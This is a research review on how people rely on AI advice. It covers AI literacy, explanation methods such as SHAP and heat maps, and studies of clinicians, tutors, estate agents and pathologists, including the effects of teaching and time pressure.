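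The other six studies tested individuals with 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions. The last column of this table shows how much receptivity changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in literacy, calculated by multiplying the published coefficients by the standard deviation of test scores. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average scorer and someone who outscores five people in six.

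| Participants | What they rated | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for four writing assignments (1–5) | −0.2 |
| 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool in six months (1–5) | −0.2 |
| 1,006 people representative of the US | Preferring AI to a person for five tasks (1–7) | −0.5 |
| 1,000 people online | General attitudes to AI products (1–7) | −0.1 |
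| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a person for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.2 |
| 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preferring AI for tasks thought to need human qualities (1–7) | −0.4 |
| | Preferring AI for tasks thought not to need them (1–7) | +0.2 |

The differences are small, but all except the last are in the same direction. Tully and colleagues suggest that AI seems magical to people who know little about it. When they see it write a funny story, they assume this takes a sense of humour and are awed that a machine should have one, whereas people who know that a program can do it by matching patterns are less impressed. People with lower test scores did agree more with statements such as that AI seems like wizardry. They were more open to AI even though they rated it as less capable, less ethical and more frightening.

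In the nationally representative sample, however, seeing AI as magical accounted for only about a tenth to a third of the link between literacy and receptivity. It accounted for half or more in the study of general attitudes, but the link in that study was very weak.

Differences between kinds of task provide better evidence for the theory. In the last study, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of two sets of ten tasks from the same fields. In news, for example, one set included writing an opinionated editorial and the other included checking facts and sources. People who knew less about AI were keener to have it do the first set of tasks, while people who knew more were keener to have it do the second. In the earlier study of 26 tasks, the link also weakened as tasks became more objective.

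Calculating a risk score from blood tests is the same kind of task as fact-checking, so these results suggest, if anything, that doctors who know more about AI are more willing to use such a score. That would fit the Romanian survey, in which health workers with AI training were more likely to want AI in their work.

Nobody in these studies was taught about AI, so the results cannot show that learning about AI makes people less open to it. Careless answering may also have contributed to the negative link between knowledge and openness. In the study of past use, the average answer was about 1.8 out of 5. People clicking at random would average 3 and do badly on the knowledge test, so a modest number of them could produce a negative link by themselves. The researchers used attention checks, which would have removed some of these people but probably not all.

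Receptivity, like trust, differs from reliance on a particular output. The study of undergraduates comes closest to measuring reliance, because the highest point on its scale was handing in the chatbot's text unchanged, and the next highest was checking the facts before handing it in. Students with lower test scores placed themselves higher on this scale. But the assignments were hypothetical, and nobody tested whether the students would catch an error.

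### Overestimating one's score with ChatGPT

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), a team led from Aalto University in Finland gave people real answers to judge. The 246 participants, all in the United States, each solved 20 logic problems from the LSAT with ChatGPT open beside the question. They had to consult it at least once per problem, and could use a button to copy the whole problem to paste into the chat.

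On average, participants got 12.98 problems right, about three more than people in an earlier study who had solved the same problems without AI. But they thought they had got 16.50 right. They had also guessed that the AI alone would solve 16.54, so many of them may have assumed that its answers were correct and taken the score they expected it to get as their own.

People who do badly on a test usually overestimate themselves most, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. Using a statistical model that can allow for a ceiling on scores, Fernandes and colleagues found this effect in the earlier sample without AI but not among people using AI. The raw averages for AI users still seem to show it, since the weakest group overestimated by 4.5 problems and the strongest by 1.7, but people who score near the maximum can't overestimate by much.

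Participants with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news article from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with these systems. According to the article, most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem. They often pasted in the question and accepted the answer, so they saw few signs that anything might be wrong. This could explain why participants in general were overconfident, but not why those with higher AI literacy judged their scores less accurately, unless they also checked less.

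A simpler explanation is that people who rate their own performance on logic problems generously will probably rate their understanding of AI generously too. The study measured literacy with SNAIL, a 31-item questionnaire that Markus and colleagues list among the self-rating scales, and participants filled it in after estimating their scores. The Louisville results are a good reason not to assume that people with high ratings knew more. The study shows that people who consider themselves AI-literate overestimate how well they do with AI, but it does not show that learning about AI causes this. A version with a knowledge test could produce different results.

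The study also used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models solve more problems of this kind, so people who expect a score of 16 or 17 may now be nearly right without being any better at noticing mistakes. The lack of checking is likely to matter more on harder problems, where current models still fail.

### When technical knowledge misleads

*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), an influential earlier study, found that data scientists made similar mistakes, even though they should be better equipped than anyone to use explanations. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, including Caruana, watched 11 data scientists work with two explanation tools and surveyed 197 more. One tool computed SHAP's feature weights, and the other drew the curves of a generalised additive model, the readable kind that Caruana's team had fitted to the pneumonia records.

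The researchers had planted common faults in a dataset about people's incomes. For example, they had replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This put a spike at 38 in the model's curve for age. One participant noticed that being 38 seemed to raise income most and could not say why, but accepted it because the chart showed it. Many others took the charts at face value or used them to justify a model they already thought was ready. Few could accurately describe what the charts meant.

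These people knew a good deal about machine learning in general. What they lacked was an accurate understanding of the particular tool, and their familiarity with charts of this kind may have hidden that from them. The pneumonia team's doctors, who could not have built the model, questioned the asthma rule because they knew what asthma does to patients. (Skill in the task itself has its own effects on how people use explanations.)

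In *The Who in XAI*, first circulated in 2021 and published in 2024, Upol Ehsan and colleagues compared people with and without an AI background. Participants watched simulated robots fetch supplies across dangerous ground. One robot gave its reasons in sentences, one only announced its moves, and one displayed a row of numbers. These were the values its program had assigned to each possible move, so they showed which move the program rated highest but not why. Nobody told the participants what the numbers meant.

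People with and without an AI background both trusted the numbers more than they should have, but for different reasons. Those with an AI background saw the numbers as a sign of logical thinking and expected to be able to use them to diagnose faults, even when they could not say what the numbers meant. Some of those without it could not understand the numbers at all and took this as a sign that the robot must be intelligent.

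In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people feel that they understand an AI, whatever their background. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw a model's verdict and could then change their answers. About half also saw SHAP's feature weights. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that half its advice was wrong. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once across the 12 cars and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice made their answers less accurate overall.

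Afterwards, participants rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent they thought it was and how responsible it was for the result. Those who felt they understood the AI better also trusted it more and assigned it more responsibility, and both were associated with more switches to wrong answers. When the researchers held trust and responsibility constant, people who felt they understood the AI better made fewer such switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people resist bad advice, but that it also raises trust and makes people feel less responsible, and that these effects outweigh the benefit.

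That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The experiment randomised who saw an explanation, not who felt they understood the AI. People who saw explanations reported slightly more understanding, but the correlation between seeing an explanation and switching to wrong answers was only 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. People also gave their ratings after making their decisions, so the switching may have produced the ratings rather than the reverse. For example, one item was whether the outcome was largely due to the AI's estimate, and someone who had changed several answers to match the AI could truthfully say yes. The experiment also doesn't show whether AI literacy would have helped, because the researchers used people's self-rated knowledge of AI only as a statistical control.

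### Does teaching help?

In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2022), Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin tested whether teaching people about machine learning changes how much they rely on a model. Some participants got a short tutorial before they made decisions with a model's help, and the tutorials varied in how interactive they were and how much they covered. Some of the cases resembled the model's training data, and the model did badly on those that didn't.

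After a tutorial, people who were good at the task themselves relied less on the model in the unfamiliar cases, which was the right response. For people who were poor at the task, having a tutorial made no difference, and neither did the type of tutorial. Learning that models fail on unfamiliar cases helps only people who can recognise such a case and come up with a better answer than the model's.

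A later trial with a chatbot was more discouraging. In *Short-term AI Literacy Intervention Does Not Reduce Over-Reliance on Incorrect ChatGPT Recommendations* (2025), Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave some secondary-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students followed about half of the incorrect recommendations. Those who had read the text did not follow significantly fewer of them, but they ignored more of the correct ones.

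A general warning can easily have this effect, because students can only respond to it by trusting every answer a little less. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the LSAT experiment had already suggested that this helps people very little.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. This is encouraging because the Aalto participants seem to have gone wrong by accepting the first answer they got. But a student may question a chatbot diligently and still finish with the wrong answer, as the people who spent an hour with He and colleagues' GPT-4 assistant often did.

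The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026), defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Article 4 originally required companies that supply AI systems, and organisations that use them, to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. This duty took effect in February 2025, and the 2026 amendment softened it.

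Given the trials so far, the loss may be modest if organisations drop only a general course on opportunities and risks. The original Article 4 also required them to consider the context in which staff would use a system. That is more promising, but the article set no syllabus or test. Article 14, on human oversight, is closer to what the doctor needs because it requires a high-risk system to be provided in a form that lets its overseers understand that system's capacities and limitations.

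### General facts or this model's failures

Haritz and colleagues argue that users who do not understand how a system works have no principled basis for deciding when to rely on it. They want schools to show pupils how machine learning works. In their example, pupils sort animal cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a decision tree and then write them as code. But in a review of 126 school activities that they cite, almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) involved pressing buttons or using a finished model without seeing inside it.

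This may well be good education, but the claim about reliance is too strong. Erlei and colleagues' participants chose better AIs from test results alone, and a pupil who can build a decision tree for animals still doesn't know when a hospital's risk model fails. Haritz and colleagues themselves say that calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do, requires knowing when the system is likely to succeed and where it goes wrong. Learning the algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing this.

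Suppose the doctor has taken a general course. She knows that models learn from past records, can be biased and sometimes fail. This doesn't help her decide what to do about a patient with a score of 35%, because it applies equally to every patient on the ward. Suppose instead that the hospital has told her that this model scores patients too high after a recent seizure, which briefly raises lactate. She can ask the nurse whether the patient had one. If he did, she has a reason to discount the score and take another blood sample, and if he didn't, she can rule out that reason for doubting the score.

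Knowing where a model fails is probably worth more to a doctor than knowing general facts about AI, because it can lead her to treat two patients differently. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The tutorials that helped some people did so in cases where the model was weak, but no teaching trial compared a general course with a list of one model's known weaknesses. Such a list can help only if the model's errors follow a pattern, someone has found that pattern, and the doctor can recognise the cases it describes.

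General knowledge is useful where no such list exists. Someone who knows that a model learns from the outcomes of patients who were treated might wonder how it rates patients who always get the best care, and think of asthma before anyone had found the rule. That is mainly a job for the people who test and buy the model, who have weeks to think about it. They can tell the doctor what they find in a sentence, but they must check it again whenever the company retrains the model.

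## How does expertise in the task change what people make of explanations?

Someone who knows little about AI may still have domain expertise, which is skill in the task that a model advises on, such as reading scans or pricing flats. This expertise ought to make explanations more useful, because an expert, unlike a novice, can compare the model's reasons with what she already knows about the task. For example, the doctor on the night shift can discount a score raised by high lactate if she knows that her patient has just had a seizure.

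Expertise can also lead people to misjudge a model's output. The doctor thought her patient looked stable, so she may dismiss a correct score because it contradicts her. She may also accept a wrong score because the reasons given for it sound like her own. Doctors worry about high lactate, so it will sound plausible to her whether or not it is a good reason to worry about this patient.

Most experiments on appropriate reliance have used novices. Fewer studies have tested experts. These studies vary more, and many used tasks that differed from the experts' usual work.

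### Dating a pregnancy by eye

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The clinicians judged 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone at first, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the same estimate plus an explanation.

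The model gave each age as a range of about two weeks. To explain each estimate, the screen marked parts of the new image and showed similar-looking parts of training images, along with the ages those parts suggested. The model itself used these comparisons to calculate the age, and the four shown made up about 80% of the calculation on average.

| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
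|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

An estimate of age is rarely exactly right, so the researchers needed a new definition of appropriate reliance. They counted a clinician's reliance as appropriate if she moved towards a model estimate that was closer to the truth than her own first estimate, or did not move towards one that was further away.

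The model's estimate cut the clinicians' error by a third. Explanations made no significant difference to error or to any measure of reliance. The clinicians' confidence rose slightly with explanations, but perhaps only because they were doing the task for the third time. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by always accepting its estimate.

Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six of the ten clinicians became more accurate, two of them by about a week, and four became less accurate, two of them by more than four days. One who improved by about a week had agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, and wrote that seeing where the model was looking had improved their trust in it. Another, whose agreement fell from 97% to 69% and whose error grew, wrote that the explanations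 "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". A third had agreed with the model every time and felt that proof of its accuracy was all the explanation they needed.

Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve (the correlation between rated helpfulness and change in error was −0.74). Nothing the researchers asked about beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit, but with ten people, only a very strong link would have shown up. Some of the differences may also be ordinary variation between rounds, since nobody did a third round without explanations. Nicolson and colleagues mention an earlier study of prescribing in which doctors' ratings of how useful an explanation was did not predict how much it influenced them, so hospitals should not count on clinicians knowing when explanations help.

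These clinicians were only partly expert in this task. Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring structures such as the head and looking up the result on a growth chart, and they aren't trained to do it by eye. Explanations based on resemblance may therefore have had little to do with how they think, and several found them confusing. One complained that the marked areas often bore no relation to the image. The clinicians' comfort with using machine learning to date pregnancies in practice also fell over the course of the study, from 4.3 out of 5 to 3.5.

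### Right and wrong advice on chest X-rays

An earlier study, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), compared radiologists with doctors from other specialties, who had less expertise in the task. Both groups diagnosed patients from chest X-rays with the help of written advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Only the radiologists thought less of the advice when it had the AI label. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had.

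A 2023 study by Gaube's team, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, added explanations as marks on the image. The 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine made more accurate diagnoses with the marks than without them (p = 0.042). The 106 radiologists showed no significant benefit (p = 0.12). Neither group became noticeably more confident in its diagnoses.

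Two p-values on either side of 0.05 do not show that the groups differed, although it makes sense that marks help people who would otherwise not know where to look. The benefit to radiologists may have been smaller, or the study may have been too small to detect it. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment could not test whether expertise helps people reject bad advice.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested that in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part. Each assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, judging how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports that they saw predictions from a standard model in three cases and from a model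 the researchers had deliberately biased in three others. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without a model, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The changes in this table come from Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, and the last column shows each change added to that 73%.

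| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | | 73% |
| Standard model | +2.9 | 76% |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | 62% |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.0 | 64% |

The biased model did about four times as much harm as the standard model did good. On these figures, if a model's bias affected one patient in five, the harm to those patients would cancel out the benefit to everyone else. Explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

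Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia too often in old people. A heat map can colour part of an X-ray, but it cannot show that the patient's age was the problem. If it colours a patch of lung, the clinician sees a sensible place to look for pneumonia. If it colours a shoulder, she may suspect the model, or she may assume the heat map is slightly imprecise and ignore it.

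These clinicians knew how to diagnose respiratory failure, but they also needed to know what a biased model's heat map looks like, which medical training does not cover. Nicolson and colleagues also cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explaining incorrect predictions made clinicians' decisions worse.

Later work on specialists also found little benefit from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The heat map's added gain was not statistically significant. As with the sonographers, nearly all the improvement came from the prediction, even though neurosurgeons read brain scans routinely.

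In a study by Senoner and colleagues, factory workers caught more errors with heat maps, but untrained people improved almost as much on the same task, so expertise was probably not the main reason for the workers' gains.

### Do explanations make clinicians trust a model?

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on trust. Of the 778 papers it screened, 10 had measured the effect of explanations on practising clinicians. Explanations raised trust in five studies, made no difference in three and had mixed effects in two. They were more likely to raise trust if they were clear, concise and relevant to clinical work. Complex or contradictory explanations could lower it.

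The count deserves little weight. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all 10 studies. One of the five positive results comes from a survey of 295 doctors in Taiwan, in which those who found the results easier to understand were also more willing to trust and use AI. This is a correlation, so the trust may have come first. Another positive study does not clearly report how many clinicians took part. One of the three studies that found no effect had only two doctors, who rated three systems. In another, the researchers used radiologists' confidence in their own readings as a substitute for trust.

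The two mixed studies give more detail about what experts do with explanations. Naiseh and colleagues studied doctors and pharmacists who used AI advice on prescriptions for cancer patients. Some skipped the explanations because they found them redundant, too complicated or too slow to read. Others misunderstood them, or searched them only for support for their first judgement. In the later study, 41 practitioners found similar cases and counterfactuals easier to understand than other explanations. The practitioners were more inclined to accept advice that came with an explanation, but explanations did not help them identify incorrect advice.

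Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, also saw people use explanations to confirm what they already thought. They asked 23 health professionals whether to admit or discharge fictional cancer patients who had COVID-19. For five patients, participants saw a model's recommendation and risk score. For another five, they also saw SHAP's feature weights and a chart that compared the patient with earlier ones. Explanations did not significantly change participants' trust in the model, satisfaction with it or sense of understanding it.

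The study gave clinicians a chance to use knowledge the model lacked. The model considered only how severe a patient's COVID-19 was likely to be, and the researchers included two patients it would wrongly send home. One had kidney trouble and other complications after chemotherapy three days earlier, which an experienced cancer clinician should recognise as an emergency whatever the model recommends. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias but also led a sizeable group of participants to rely on the model too much. Each condition included only one patient the model would wrongly send home, which is too few to show which effect is larger. The study did find that explanations helped less experienced staff learn about the disease. More participants wanted to know how uncertain the model was (22 of 23) than wanted its reasons (20).

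### When two explanations disagree

An expert who checks an explanation against her own knowledge assumes that it gives the model's reasons. But two standard explanation methods can give different reasons for the same output, and both can be correct.

Suppose a model starts at a 10% risk. It adds 20 points if the patient has a high heart rate, fast breathing or both, and five for a long stay in hospital. A patient with all three features scores 35%. One method changes each feature to normal in turn and measures how far the score falls. Heart rate and breathing get no credit, because either one alone keeps the 20 points in place, so length of stay ranks first with five points. SHAP instead splits the 20 points equally, so heart rate and breathing get 10 each and length of stay comes last. A doctor would find SHAP's list much more sensible, although both lists explain the same prediction.

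Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units what they would do in such a situation. The model in the study warns staff up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs are likely to trigger an alarm. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw two lists of the three main factors behind the warning, each from a different explanation method. For the first patient, one list had the vital sign that later triggered the alarm at the top, and the other left it out. For the second, both lists included the right vital sign but in different positions.

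The disagreement did not bother most of the clinicians as long as the warning was right. They would examine the patient anyway, and a senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. A senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously even with a poor explanation, because finding out what was wrong was the staff's job. But the same senior doctor said that a piece of information out of context in an explanation could make them less certain.

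This is a sensible way to treat an alarm. If the right response to every alert is to examine the patient, the reasons for it matter less than whether something is wrong. The reasons matter more when the doctor has to choose a treatment, or when going to one patient means leaving another.

However, every warning in the exercise was correct and the clinicians only described what they would do, so the exercise did not show whether a disagreement between explanations would make them more suspicious of a false alarm. Twelve of the 14 also said they trusted the tool more when it matched their own thinking. In the invented example, this habit would lead a doctor to prefer SHAP's list, which is harmless. But a hospital that chose its explanation method by asking senior staff which one made most sense could end up with the one that best hides a model's odd behaviour, such as the asthma rule, which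 the pneumonia team found because it did not make sense.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that junior clinicians need explanations more than senior ones, who rely on experience and come to trust a tool through its results. This fits the X-ray study in which non-radiologists benefited from marks on the image. But only two of the 14 participants linked the need for explanations to experience, and only three had worked for less than ten years, so the conclusion rests partly on what senior staff think their juniors need.

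### Tutors who overruled good advice

Outside medicine, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups read short messages in which a tutor praised a student, then judged whether the praise was effective. Effective praise mentions something specific the student did, such as persisting with a hard problem, so "good job" does not count. Everyone had a brief lesson on this first.

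GPT-4 gave a verdict on each message, and the researchers picked the messages so that GPT-4 was right on 16 out of every 20. In some rounds participants also saw its written explanation, highlighted phrases or both. The table leaves out the rounds with highlights, which had no significant effect on reliance.

| | Accuracy | Followed correct verdicts | Followed incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
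| Tutors, no AI | 69.6% | | |
| Tutors, verdict only | 70.3% | 79.4% | 66.0% |
| Tutors, verdict with written reasons | 72.6% | 84.4% | 75.0% |
| Others, no AI | 71.4% | | |
| Others, verdict only | 74.2% | 86.6% | 75.5% |
| Others, verdict with written reasons | 74.8% | 88.5% | 79.7% |

Tutors overruled the AI more often than the other group did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, overruling it more often lowered their accuracy. Written reasons led both groups to follow more of the AI's verdicts, correct and incorrect, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Both groups scored below the 80% they would have reached by accepting every verdict.

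Chen and colleagues call this a paradox of expertise, but the tutors were no better than the other participants at judging praise on their own. The short lesson may have removed any difference, or tutoring may not teach people to assess other tutors' messages. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. So the study shows that people with a relevant job can be more sceptical of an AI without being better at the task, but it provides little evidence about people who are better.

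The tutors' extra scepticism was slightly selective. When shown verdicts alone, they followed correct ones 13 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, compared with 11 points for the others. This difference may be chance, and it helped the tutors much less than rejecting correct advice hurt them. If the AI had been right only half the time, the two groups would have done about equally well. Whether an expert's scepticism helps therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as the expert's skill.

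### Learning which cases to hand over

*Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which explanations helped professionals judge their own ability instead of the AI's answer. Participants decided whether to make a prediction themselves or hand it to an AI, without seeing what the AI would predict. Before they began, some saw charts of how the AI generally used each piece of information, such as how an apartment's size affected its predicted price (global explanations, computed with SHAP).

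In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of four apartments from eight characteristics. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real price.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share they expected to get right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Share they got right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Apartments handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, including the AI's predictions | €335,426 | €183,929 |

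Agents who saw the charts were less overconfident and handed over more apartments, but they did not become significantly better at pricing. If they had only handed over more apartments, with the same average errors as before on those they kept and those they handed over, the overall error would have fallen to about €290,000. Most of the improvement probably came from better choices about which apartments to keep.

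The researchers checked this by making each agent decide whether to price one apartment themselves or delegate it to the AI before seeing its details. If the charts had taught agents about pricing, those who kept that apartment should have priced it better too, but they did not. The agents also trusted the AI more after seeing the charts, which partly explains why they delegated more often but not why they got better at choosing which apartments to delegate.

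The second experiment, in April 2025, recruited 200 finance and insurance workers to predict whether borrowers would repay loans, and kept the 152 who had paid attention. Explanations cut the gap between people's expected and actual scores from 11.8 percentage points to 4.2. They also raised the share of loans people handed over from 53.5% to 59.1%, and accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%.

Confidence fell mainly among people who thought the AI's approach differed from their own. The researchers suggest that the difference drew their attention to something they had overlooked. For example, a loan officer who discovers that the AI gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client may wonder how well she judges new clients. That is plausible, but the researchers did not control who noticed a difference. People who noticed one may have studied the charts more carefully or already been more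 open to doubt.

The result conflicts less with the medical studies than it seems to, because the participants never had to decide whether a particular answer was right, so no explanation could persuade them to accept a wrong one. They only had to notice where their own judgement was weak. Even so, the estate agents' average error was larger than the €113,524 it would have been if they had left every apartment to the AI.

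Explanations also reduced people's confidence in cases they were good at. In a preliminary test, people working alone had predicted some of the loans correctly about 80% of the time. Participants without explanations put their chance of getting these loans right at 69.8%, which was already too low, and those with explanations put it at 66.2%. Those with explanations did not hand over significantly more of these loans. But experts who underestimate themselves on cases they handle well have less reason to overrule a model when it gets one wrong.

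## What does time pressure do to the use of AI advice?

To use a model's score well, the doctor on the night shift has to judge the patient for herself, read the reasons for the score and compare the two. With nine other patients waiting, she may have to cut one of these steps short, and the effect on her decision depends on which step it is.

If a clinician short of time doesn't form her own judgement, she has little to compare with the model's score and will probably follow it. If she skips the explanation, it can neither help nor mislead her. If she rushes the comparison between her judgement and the score, she is likely to keep whichever came first. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from the first figure they see and adjust away from it, which takes effort and working memory, and under time pressure they stop adjusting sooner. The first figure is the model's if the score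 was already on her screen, and her own if she examined the patient before looking. A deadline could therefore make people rely on a model more or less.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues that supports part of this account. When people had longer to make a prediction with an AI's help, they moved further from its answer and closer to what they knew themselves.

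### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how a time limit affected 28 pathology staff (25 pathologists, two residents and one other). The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumour cells. Pathologists routinely do this by eye because counting takes too long. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA.

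All participants judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The screen also marked the cells the AI had detected and showed examples to explain its reasoning, so nobody saw advice without an explanation. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

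| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average normalised reliance | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI made estimates more accurate overall. It also seemed to reduce the effect of the time limit, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

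To count overturned judgements, the researchers treated a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold that one method of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI's estimate. In 29 others, the AI led an expert from the wrong side to the right one. So experts who crossed the threshold to agree with the AI introduced more mistakes than they corrected, even though the AI brought experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

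The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the share of correct judgements that experts gave up when the AI was wrong must be higher. The paper does not report that share. But the AI may not have caused all 38 mistakes. An expert who estimates 27% one day may well estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice, and no expert did both rounds without the AI to show how often that happens.

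Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, but the estimates involved were eight points further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pressure makes automation bias more severe. The evidence for this is weak. The difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only 19 cases on each side and the errors varied widely, and the researchers did not test it for significance.

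The evidence that reliance rose is somewhat better. The researchers measured it with a variant of weight of advice:

normalised reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |advice − final|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, not its direction, so any change in the estimate is treated as some reliance. For the doctor who first estimated 20%, saw a score of 35% and settled on 29%, the result is 9 ÷ (9 + 6) = 0.6, the same as her weight of advice. If she had instead moved away from the score, to 14%, her weight of advice would have been −0.4, but her normalised reliance would have been 6 ÷ (6 + 21), or about 0.22.

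Hurried estimates are probably more erratic. If experts' answers varied more from one round to the next under the time limit, normalised reliance could have risen without any increase in their attention to the AI. The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but that test cannot distinguish greater attention to the AI from more variable answers.

A second analysis estimated how much weight the experts gave to the AI's figure and to their own first figure in their final answers. Under the time limit, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on their own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. But the experts and the AI looked at the same images, so their estimates would tend to agree even if the experts ignored the advice. Time pressure probably made these experts rely on the AI a little more, but the study can't show exactly how much.

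Experience was more strongly associated with reliance on the AI than the time limit was. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four bands, from under five years of experience to over 15, and normalised reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up. The gap between the top and bottom bands was about 0.18, three times the effect of the time limit. People who had been more confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less. But the lowest band had only two participants, while the highest had 15. The analysis left out time pressure, so it does not show whether experience helps most when people are in a hurry. Relying less is also not always better, as the tutors' results showed.

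The researchers recruited through their professional network, so the participants may not be typical of pathologists. The countdown also differed from the time pressure of a working day, which comes from the number of specimens waiting. A pathologist with a full tray can spend ten seconds on an easy slide and four minutes on a hard one. The countdown on every image prevented this, although shifting time to the hard cases may be the most useful thing a hurried expert can do.

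### More reliance in some studies, less in others

Rosbach and colleagues expected reliance on AI advice to rise under time pressure, but they acknowledge that earlier studies disagree. In one experiment by Rice and colleagues, people searched for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid, and those under time pressure relied on it more. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

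*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a related result by Rice and Keller (2009). People with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. People under time pressure followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. When a machine is much more accurate than its users, a deadline can improve their decisions by leaving them no time to second-guess it.

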